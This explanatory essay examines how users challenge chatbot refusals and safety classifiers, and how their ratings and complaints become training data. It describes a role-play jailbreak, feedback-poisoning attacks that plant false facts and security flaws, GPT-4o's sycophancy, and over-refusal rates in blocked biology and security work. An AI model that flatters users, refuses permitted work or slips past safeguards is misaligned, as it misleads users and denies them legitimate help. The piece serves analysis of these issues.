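# When user complaints and jailbreak attempts become training data: does contestation still work?

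## How people challenge AI systems, and what a challenge can achieve

In AI research, contestation means challenging an AI system's decision, or the rule behind it, in a way that calls for a response. People who use chatbots do something like this every day. They argue when a chatbot declines to help, press the thumbs-down button, post a screenshot of a foolish refusal, appeal against a ban, report a flaw to the company, or look for wording that gets past the safeguards. AI companies collect many of these challenges and use them as data, so a complaint about one refusal, or a trick that worked once, may help to train the next version of the system. Engineers can use a challenge this way even if nobody at the company responds to it.

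In a hypothetical example, an emergency department nurse is looking after a patient who has swallowed castor beans, which contain the toxin ricin. She asks a chatbot how long to observe the patient and which blood tests to repeat. The chatbot's safeguards block the question because ricin can be used as a weapon. The nurse thinks the block is a mistake and wants to challenge it.

### How a system comes to block a question

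A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training sets the billions of numbers on which those predictions depend. The model first learns from an enormous body of text, and the company then adjusts it towards answers that people prefer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the usual method. Human raters compare two answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns from their choices to predict which answers people will like, and its scores steer further training. Refusals come partly from the same process. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal over a recipe for poison, training makes the refusal more likely.

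Those numbers normally don't change once the company releases the model. The nurse's protest can change the next reply, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. The model itself stays the same until the company trains it again, a step called retraining, which may use conversations like hers.

Many companies also run a safety classifier alongside the model, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it rates as harmful. It typically scores each request and blocks any that score at or above a chosen threshold. Blocking a harmless request is called a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is called a false negative.

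Lowering the classifier's threshold stops more dangerous questions but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 questions about poisons come from people planning to hurt someone (the figures are invented). With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier might stop 16 of the 20 and block 2,000 harmless questions. With a threshold of 0.2, it might stop 19 and block 9,000 harmless ones. The lower threshold stops three more dangerous questions but adds 7,000 false positives, and at either setting more than 99 percent of the blocked questions are harmless. Retraining the classifier on better examples can reduce both kinds of error if it helps the classifier separate the two groups more sharply.

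Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost every question about biology. The blocked requests included a safety margin, which is a set of requests that are very probably harmless but that the company blocks anyway to miss fewer dangerous ones. A blocked biology question goes to a less capable model, Opus 5, an arrangement known as a fallback, so a nurse using such a system would still get an answer.

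She cannot tell why the classifier blocked her question. It may have misread a clinical question. The company may knowingly block some harmless questions, including hers, as a safety margin. Or the company may not want its strongest model to answer any toxicology questions, in which case the classifier worked as designed and her objection is to the policy.

### The kinds of challenge

Arguing back is the quickest thing to try, and how well it works depends heavily on what the user says. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in 5,970 simulated conversations, using 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. Another AI model wrote the user's messages, following a set script of moves. The researchers scored each conversation against a checklist of the harmless information the user needed, which averaged about 18 items. First replies supplied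 between 10.5 and 37.6 percent of the checklist. When the user went on to explain the purpose, the total rose to between 37.0 and 75.2 percent. When the user only protested, reworded the request or gave filler replies such as "I see", it reached between 15.3 and 49.6 percent. In individual replies, stating a legitimate purpose brought 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than the model's average, while challenges that added no information brought 7.1 points less.

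So the nurse does better to say that she has a patient in front of her than to call the refusal absurd. But the model can't verify this, and someone with worse intentions can type the same sentence. Zheng and colleagues designed their test conversations to have a harmless purpose, but in every model they tested, explanations also raised the share of conversations containing at least one harmful reply, by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

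Arguing with the model may also have no effect on the system that blocked the request. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, so a user who switches back to Fable may trigger the same block again while the original question is still in the conversation. The page recommends editing the earlier message. Adding an argument after that message would leave the text that triggered the block in the conversation.

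Rating an answer takes less effort and conveys less information. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people about ChatGPT in May 2023 and analysed the feedback buttons in its interface. They concluded that the design encourages simple, frequent, one-way feedback from individuals about performance, and discourages users from discussing a problem or raising it as a group. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also uses the thumbs-down button as the first step for reporting a safety or legal concern, so a user who disliked the tone of a reply and a user who found something dangerous start from the same icon.

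Public complaints bring in an audience. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes, including one over a wellness chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States. An executive first accused a user of making up complaints about the chatbot. The association acknowledged the problem only as evidence and public attention grew, and then shut the chatbot down.

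An appeal is a request to review a particular decision, usually a ban or the removal of content. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 for every 100 appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This channel doesn't help the nurse, because she hasn't been banned. Anthropic tells users whose requests are wrongly blocked to press "Send feedback". It says these reports help it narrow the safeguards, but it doesn't promise to reply or to review the request.

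People who report flaws, such as a security researcher who finds a gap in the safeguards, often want the company to block more. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that after the company learned of a technique that got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Companies therefore receive conflicting challenges, and a fix for the researcher's complaint can create new false positives for people like the nurse.

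People who jailbreak a chatbot, or get round its safeguards, do not ask the company for anything. If the nurse pretends to be writing a crime novel and the chatbot answers, she gets what she needs but the rule does not change. She also takes a risk, because OpenAI, for example, lists attempts to bypass safeguards among its reasons for issuing an account warning. Pi and colleagues call this resistance rather than contestation, because people who evade a system do not usually call anyone to account. Someone may still jailbreak a chatbot to express a serious objection to a rule, but the company would have to infer the objection from the behaviour.

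### Feedback and contestation

Feedback gives a company information that it may use but need not answer, whereas contestation demands a response. Complaint-handling standards have long drawn a similar distinction. *Feedback or Complaint?*, a leaflet from the Australian court office Funds in Court, takes its definitions from the international standard on complaints. Feedback covers opinions, comments and expressions of interest or concern, while a complaint expresses dissatisfaction "where a response or resolution is explicitly or implicitly expected or legally required".

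On that definition, the difference lies in what the sender expects, which the channel may be unable to convey. Suppose the nurse types into the feedback box, "Please review this block and tell me why you made it." She is contesting a decision, but the company receives her message as feedback. Much of the trouble in this subject comes from that mismatch, and better wording does not fix it.

In design research, *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) also distinguishes tools that let expert users correct a system so that it makes better decisions from processes that let people affected by a decision appeal it. A system can have excellent correction tools and still give those people no way to appeal.

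Rewording a question falls outside contestation for another reason. Researchers call it recourse when people change their own input to get a different result. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), a person seeking recourse treats the decision as correct, while a person contesting it treats it as wrong. A nurse who deletes the word "ricin" from a blocked question and tries again is using recourse, whatever she thinks of the block. Advice to edit and retry may get her an answer, but it gives her no way to tell the company that her first question was fine.

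If she contests the block, she needs grounds. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information that is enough to start a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. A screenshot and a line about her job might reasonably get a person to review the block. Overturning it could take more, such as proof that she is a nurse or that the company's policy allows clinical questions about poisoning. If the policy doesn't allow such questions, no evidence about her case will help, and she has to challenge the policy itself.

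### Case remedy, rule change and reasoned answer

A challenge can produce three results worth having, and they make a fair measure for every channel.

A case remedy corrects the decision for the person who challenged it. For the nurse, this means that the full model answers her question or the company lifts the restriction on her account. The remedy has to come quickly, because an answer that arrives after the patient has gone home does little more than correct the record. The fallback to a weaker model makes the block less severe but leaves open whether it was right.

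A rule change alters the policy, threshold or model that produced the decision. The company might retrain its classifier so that it allows questions about treating a poisoned patient but blocks questions about making the poison. Other nurses would benefit, most without knowing anyone had complained.

In a reasoned answer, the company explains what it decided about the challenge and why. It might say that its classifier mislabeled the challenger's question, or that the company is keeping the block because it cannot verify who is asking and thinks the risk is too high. Even if she dislikes the second reply, she could learn from it what she would have to argue next.

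The company writes the notice that accompanies a block before a user objects, so the notice cannot address her objection. Such prewritten explanations have limits even as a courtesy. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI system's replies and found that explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Those refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, so the result bears only indirectly on safety blocks.

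A challenge can achieve one of the three results without the others. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the Fable 5 biology classifier and reported about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. The company expected health professionals to get more help with clinical tasks, but toxicology stayed among the subjects that trigger a fallback. A question about treating ricin poisoning is both clinical and toxicological, so the rule could improve for nearly everyone who had complained about it while this nurse stayed blocked. Pi and colleagues found a starker example at Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The company restricted minors' access to chats after press scrutiny and pressure from regulators, before the courts had resolved any of the individual lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

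A challenge can also correct individual decisions while leaving the system in place. For four years the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as robodebt, that compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people notices of debt. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, recount that people could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned debts because of faults in the scheme as a whole. The government kept using the scheme, and conceded that it was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. Each successful appeal had corrected one debt, and many people who received notices never appealed. In Arkansas, Pi and colleagues report, officials granted back pay to people whose home-care hours an algorithm had cut, but resisted auditing or withdrawing the algorithm. The state eventually abandoned it after lawsuits and a public outcry.

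A successful appeal may not come with an explanation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) commits the company to reversing an enforcement action after a successful appeal, but says only that it "may" notify users of the details and reasons for the original decision. A user could regain an account without learning what had gone wrong or how to avoid losing it again.

Now suppose the nurse presses "Send feedback", the company adds her report to its training data, and six weeks later the chatbot answers questions like hers. Nobody has replied to her, reopened her case or asked her opinion of the new rule. This is absorption, which means using a challenge to improve a system while giving the challenger no remedy in their case, no reasoned answer and no say over the rule. Calling it absorption leaves open whether the company did anything wrong. The nurse may have wanted only a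 chatbot that worked, which she now has, or she may also have been owed an answer, which a better classifier does not supply. Either way, much depends on what companies do with a report or a thumbs-down after a user submits it.

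## How ratings and complaints become training signals

When a user presses thumbs-down under a reply, the company stores the rating with the surrounding conversation and later uses some of these records to train a new version of the model. First, it must decide whether it may use the conversation, remove personal details, discard records that look useless, work out what the user was objecting to and turn the objection into a number. A complaint can be dropped at any of these steps, and if it passes them all, very little of what the user wrote remains.

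### What a rating hands over

When a user rates a chatbot's response, the company usually collects the rest of the conversation too. OpenAI trains by default on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts, and its *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains how to opt out by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". But that page and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* both state that if a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may still train on the entire conversation. Google publishes a set of privacy questions, updated in August 2026, with its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. They explain that users who have turned off the "Keep Activity" setting and then send feedback also send Google the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files in them. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and a set of consumer FAQs (2025)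 from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, contain similar rules.

| Company | May it train on ordinary consumer chats? | What may it use when a user sends a rating? | How long does it keep rated material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | The entire conversation, even after an opt-out | Its two help pages give no period |
| Google | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | The feedback and, with Keep Activity off, the last 24 hours of chats | Up to three years |
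| Anthropic | Yes, if the user allows it | The entire related conversation | Up to five years |
| xAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | The feedback, even after an opt-out | No fixed period |

Meta similarly tells people who chat with a business through its AI that it may use their feedback and messages to improve its systems. Facebook's December 2025 privacy policy also covers prompts, replies and feedback given to Meta's AI, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025).

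Until it changed its rule in 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had turned on a setting that allowed it. Writing for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Wheeler (2025) describes the new rule as opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, because the company may train on chats unless the user disables the setting. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* uses the wording "if you choose to allow us to". Both descriptions fit the same setting, but they differ on how to treat a user who accepts the terms without changing it.

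Opting out also has limits. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, it does not remove a user's chats from models already trained or from training runs already under way. If a safety classifier flags a conversation, the company may still use it to improve its internal safety models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that the company keeps chats flagged as violating its usage policy for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so a mistaken score can remain for years after the conversation that would prove the mistake is gone. OpenAI may train on personal users' content from sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, whatever their setting, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

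Different rules apply if the nurse is using her hospital's account. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business customers' chats by default. But under the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a rating from one employee may release the conversation for training, unless the account's owner has switched off ratings for the whole organisation. By contrast, in OpenAI's Playground, where developers try out models, the thumbs-down button appears only after the account owner has agreed to share feedback. A hospital has good reason to keep such buttons off, since one click could send a patient's details to an outside company, but doing so would also remove the nurse's easiest way to report that the block was wrong.

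Anthropic collects some data whether or not anyone complains. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic to those two models for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had promised no retention. Anthropic has said it will not train new Claude models on this traffic, and that it keeps the traffic for purposes that include catching attacks and reducing false positives.

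Privacy protections make it harder for users to get a reply to their feedback. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's identity before using it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the user's account. These precautions are sensible, particularly for medical conversations, but an employee who reads the nurse's complaint six months later and agrees with it may be unable to identify the nurse and reply.

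### Sorting and labelling

Companies then clean the data. OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, and Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. Meta also removes duplicates and low-quality content. Cleaning can weaken a complaint. The nurse's best argument, "My patient is six and swallowed two beans," is also sensitive health information. If a company removed duplicate complaints, the same sentence sent by five hundred nurses would count as one complaint.

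Companies publish little about how they sort what remains. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, scored xAI 0 on disclosing the main sources of usage data behind its model. Google does explain that its human reviewers judge whether a sample of replies was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve later answers. So a person may well read the complaint, but their job is to write a better answer for the next user, and nothing in the process sends a better answer to the user who complained.

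Academic researchers have had to sort the feedback in public chat logs themselves. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Most of the conversations came from LMSYS, where people were trying out and comparing models. The rest came from WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in return for their logs. They used one label for praise and four for dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something missing. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, most of it negative. None of the labels records whether the user wanted a decision reversed or explained.

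Hand-labelling is slow, so Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the time, label feedback. On whole conversations, it caught 35.9 percent of the messages that contained feedback, so nearly two-thirds were missed before anyone had considered whether the feedback was right. Of the messages it flagged, 61.1 percent did contain feedback. A current model would presumably do better.

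Feedback that the labeller finds may also have to pass a filter. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes an AI filter meant to keep only feedback that should change the answer for every future user with the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that message is removed because it states a personal need. The filter kept 47.9 percent of the negative feedback, and a human annotator who reviewed 165 of its decisions marked 86.1 percent as correct. This filtering suits training data well but serves contestation badly, because it removes complaints that the model got a particular user's case wrong.

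Complaints like the nurse's are scarce. In samples from the two collections, Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5 percent of replies in LMSYS and under 1 percent in WildChat, and were not noticeably more common before negative feedback. People were mostly unhappy with answers they had received. A company that trains on ratings in general will therefore learn much more about bad answers than about wrongful refusals, unless it collects complaints about blocks separately and retrains the classifier on them.

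### One score for people who disagree

The company now needs a form of the complaint that training can use. If the data consist of pairs of answers, with a record of which one a rater preferred, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each answer a score, r, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a rater will choose the first:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

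The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 percent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. For a single pair, the match can be exact. If A wins a share p of the comparisons, the gap settles at ln(p/(1 − p)).

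A thumbs-down rates a single reply, with no second reply to compare it with. A reviewer can write one, as Google's reviewers do, or the company can use a training method that works with single ratings. One such method, KTO, directly raises the probability of replies that users liked and lowers that of replies they disliked.

In an invented example, raters compare two answers to a question about a poison. Answer A is a short instruction to call the emergency services, and answer B is full clinical guidance. Ninety percent of the raters are members of the public, who choose A with probability 0.7, and the other ten percent are clinicians, who choose A with probability 0.1. A therefore wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64 of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58. Further training pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring answer,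 so clinicians also get A, although they chose B nine times in ten.

Suppose the clinicians complain and send twice as many ratings as before. A's share becomes (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1)/1.1, or 59 percent, and the gap shrinks to about 0.37, but A still wins. The clinicians would have to send 4.5 times their original number of ratings to produce a tie. If they sent more than that, everybody would get B, including the people who wanted to be told to call an ambulance.

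The clinicians lose partly because the reward model's training data doesn't identify them as clinicians. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a rating but doesn't appear in the data. If the question had mentioned an emergency department, the reward model could have learned to score B higher for similar questions. The paper shows that without such a clue, ordinary preference learning combines people's views as a Borda count does, a voting rule in which an option earns a point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks below it.

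A Borda count is a simple majority vote when there are two answers, but with three it can go against the majority. Suppose 100 raters rank a blunt answer, an answer with a warning, and a refusal, with two points for first place and one for second. Sixty rank them in that order, while forty put the warning first, the refusal second and the blunt answer last. The blunt answer earns 120 points. The answer with a warning earns 60 from the first group and 80 from the second, and wins with 140, even though sixty raters preferred the blunt one. Without the refusal, which nobody ranked first, the blunt answer wins by 60 to 40. The company chooses which answers raters see, so it can settle such a dispute without meaning to.

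Strength of feeling can also get lost. If the clinicians in the earlier example make up 30 percent of the raters, A still wins by 52 percent to 48. But the gap among clinicians is 2.20 in favour of B, while the gap among the public is 0.85 in favour of A. If those gaps measure how much each group cares, which is a big assumption, then averaging them by group size puts B slightly ahead. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes that reward models estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range would alert the company to a disagreement, but somebody would still have to decide whose side to take, or whether to give the two groups different answers.

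### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company trains a model on several scores at once, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls reward signals. They measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

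The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, finished the next day, and started to withdraw it on April 28.

Adding a signal can weaken a check even if no one removes the check. In an invented example, the original signal scores an honest reply at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.4, while the user-rating signal scores them at 0.3 and 0.8. If the original signal carries 80 percent of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.86 to 0.48. If it carries 40 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.64 to 0.58, even though the original signal's scores haven't changed.

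The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It did not quantify how much each change contributed. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

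The company's tests failed for a related reason. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just been used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in it.

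OpenAI's response was more encouraging. It watched early usage, including user feedback, for two days, decided that the model was misbehaving, changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and restored the old version on the Monday. Within days, users in general had a public explanation and a promise that OpenAI would block future launches over such behaviour even when user trials look good. This time people at the company had interpreted the feedback, whereas training had only added it up. Users wanted different things from GPT-4o, and some later campaigned to keep it.

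Sycophancy is easy to mistake for responsiveness. If a user disputes a correct statement about a drug dose and the chatbot gives in, the user is pleased and presses thumbs-up. A chatbot that checked the objection, kept its answer and explained why would have responded to the challenge, but might have received a thumbs-down. Responding well to pushback means changing the reply for a good argument but not for mere annoyance. Models can make this distinction at least some of the time, since users who explained their purpose in conversations simulated by Zheng and colleagues got much further than users who only protested. But ratings record whether the user was satisfied, so training on them can't separate good explanations from giving in, and giving in is easier for a model to learn.

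Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. In a sample they read, some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused, and some in LMSYS encouraged a jailbroken model to carry on. A company that rewards whatever users praise would also reward these responses.

### Does training on real conversations work?

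The evidence is mixed, and part of the dispute is about how to measure success. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers for logged conversations in which users had complained. GPT-4o-mini is stronger than most of the models in those logs. In one version, they gave it only the original question, and in the other they added the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind.

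Training on answers informed by the user's complaint helped models with easy questions but hurt them on hard ones. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, these models did better in three of four comparisons and tied in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, they did worse in all four. The largest drop was from 51.66 to 31.80, for Mistral trained on WildChat. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. They also trained models with KTO, using only whether the user was pleased or displeased. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed and its WildBench results got worse, while Mistral improved in most comparisons.

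Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful but that the usual tests fail to detect its usefulness. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and made four flawed versions of each, planting one mistake in each version, for a total of 2,000 flawed answers. In one flawed answer, they deleted the condition from a database command, so that it erased every user instead of only the inactive ones. Then they had two models revise the answers, with and without feedback about the mistake. They repeated the exercise with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

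Feedback helped in every comparison. On the real conversations, it raised the share of issues resolved from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. On the planted mistakes, the share rose from 86.3 to 95.6 percent for the larger model and from 42.7 to 77.9 percent for the smaller one.

The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and had another AI model judge which of the two revisions was better. On the real conversations, the judge chose the fixed answer in 34 percent of cases for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a likely reason in a further test, which showed that a model judges less accurately on questions where it could not have found the mistake without help. If the nurse's correction relies on knowledge about ricin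 poisoning that the company's models lack, an AI judge drawn from those models is less likely to recognize that she is right, so her correction could pass every filter and still be rejected in favor of a smoother answer.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not retrain a model, so they show that complaints contain useful information but not that training would pass it on to later users. Second, on real conversations they tested whether the revision had addressed the user's feedback, so a revision that gave in to a mistaken user would pass. Agreement between the automatic check and human annotators was high for the planted mistakes (0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but only 0.24 for the real conversations. The results on the planted mistakes, where the right answer was known, are the better evidence.

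### Poisoned feedback and organised dissent

Some users rate replies dishonestly to plant a behaviour in the next version of a model, an attack called feedback poisoning. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the replies. The attacker's prompts sometimes led the model to produce a false statement, which the attacker upvoted each time.

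The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned. Before the attack, the model chose a false description of an invented animal in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51 or 65 percent, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. A hundred poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones still produced a rate of 73 percent. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine quality check would have missed the attack.

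The attack was weaker when the model had to write its own answer. It produced a planted security flaw in 60 percent of its programming solutions, but it repeated false facts only after heavy poisoning, reaching 16 percent of answers when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues call the two training methods' results comparable, but the multiple-choice figure for the invented animal was about 11 percent with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, and 51 percent with the other method. They did not test commercial systems, which may have defences they could not examine.

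The clinicians could not win by doubling their ratings, because a majority had rated the same two answers. Here, 100 ratings can beat 10,000 because nobody else was rating statements about the invented animal, and Hillel and colleagues suspect that honest ratings on other subjects do little to cancel a consistent push on one. An honest minority could also benefit from this effect. Few people ask how to treat ricin poisoning, so a few dozen nurses might shift the model's answers on that subject, provided the company kept their ratings.

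A defence against poisoning might discard these ratings, because it would naturally look for bursts of similar ratings that push in one direction and disagree with most other users. Two hundred nurses who follow their professional association's advice and mark down the same refusal would fit that description just as well as one attacker with two hundred accounts. In the clinicians' example, a filter that discarded their ratings as anomalous would raise A's share from 64 to 70 percent, and the reward model would then show more agreement than there was among the raters.

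Fact-checking removes some of the difficulty. A company can confirm that an animal is invented, however many people upvote it, and can test whether a piece of code is secure. But fact-checking can't settle whether a chatbot should discuss ricin with someone who says she is a nurse, because that is a dispute about the rule. A company could cap the number of ratings it counts from each account, which would hinder an attacker with only a few accounts. It could also send clusters of unusual ratings to a human reviewer instead of deleting them. The reviewer would want to know who sent the ratings and why, and might need to contact the senders, which is hard once the company has separated the feedback from the people who gave it.

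## How complaints about refusals move the line between allowed and blocked

A complaint about a block usually concerns the safety classifier rather than the chatbot, so training the chatbot on user ratings doesn't fix it. A company that wants to block fewer harmless requests can raise the classifier's threshold or retrain it. It can also relax the classifier only for people whose identity and work it has checked. In 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and offered relaxed safeguards to verified professionals.

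### Why companies block harmless requests on purpose

A classifier's only input is text, and in some fields harmless and harmful work produce similar text. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work could look much like a request for help with a poison. Knowledge that can be used for both good and harm is called dual-use.

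The classifier's scores are also imprecise, and the safety margin leaves room for errors. Without it, the threshold would sit exactly where the company thinks harmful requests begin, and the filter would miss any that scored slightly too low. Anthropic says a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. The margin also makes some jailbreaks less harmful, because one that gets only slightly past the filter may reach only the harmless material in the margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made its cybersecurity margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

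After the model's relaunch in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. They should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk dual-use work, such as breaking into a client's network to test its defences, until the company can better limit access to people it trusts. Low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning public systems, often gets through, but a large fraction is blocked because of the margin. Benign work, such as debugging or fixing a known flaw, should get through, and Anthropic says any blocks there are probably false positives caused by the margin.

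Users can base a complaint on the list. For example, someone blocked while fixing a known flaw can point to the entry that allows it. But being right may not be enough, because the company already accepts that most requests in the margin are harmless and blocks them anyway. A user who says only "my question was harmless" tells the company nothing new.

A complaint is more useful if it shows engineers a distinction the classifier has missed. The developer yurukusa (2026), who publishes an independent guide to such blocks, advises people to report the exact text of two messages, one that the classifier allows and one that it blocks. If the two differ by a single harmless word, engineers can see what triggered the block.

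### The launch of Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the filter sent almost every biology question to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic argued that Fable could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and that misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for the research needed to build a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic told developers in its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* that it had tuned the safeguards "first for robustness" and would reduce false positives after launch.

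The case for a crude filter is reasonable if the danger is as great as the company believes. Programmers got a stronger model sooner, and biologists could still use the older one. But outsiders have little means of judging the danger. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, although the company had let outsiders examine other risks. A biologist who thinks the filter is too strict therefore has to dispute a risk assessment without knowing whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

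Outside testers got very different figures for how often the filter triggered. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8 percent of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. The results are compatible because the index averages over many kinds of work, while Vals AI's figure covers only the fields the filter targets. Some of the blocked questions may have been ones Anthropic meant to block, so neither figure is a false-positive rate.

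Vals AI also published two sets of scores for the model, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Users could reasonably disagree about which is fairer. An adequate answer from Opus serves the nurse nearly as well as one from Fable, but a researcher who needs Fable's extra ability loses the whole benefit of the new model.

Security practitioners complained within days. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Varin Khera, chief technology officer of the security company SECStrike.ai. In SECStrike.ai's tests, the filter's false-positive rate on legitimate security prompts was significantly higher than the roughly 5 percent Khera attributed to Anthropic. One common trigger was "CVE", the term for an entry in a public catalogue of known software flaws. Khera objected that the filter locked security professionals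 out when they most needed the model.

The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* gives the 5 percent as a share of all sessions, which is a different measure from how often a particular group of users is blocked. Suppose security professionals account for 4 of every 100 sessions, and the filter interrupts all 4 and one other. The overall rate is 5 percent, but the rate for security professionals is 100 percent.

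The same article describes a report by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He saw the model switch at the start of nearly every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including one in which the user had typed only "hello!". Anthropic's classifiers also check material that users don't type, such as the chatbot's memory, which might explain a block like this. But Famulare had loaded no files or code, and a user in that position has no obvious wording to fix.

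Complaints continued after the July relaunch. It came with a new cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic said would flag more harmless coding. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports that users on Reddit and elsewhere said the filters were blocking ordinary software work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a similar warning in June, when it agreed to make its hidden limits on AI research requests visible.

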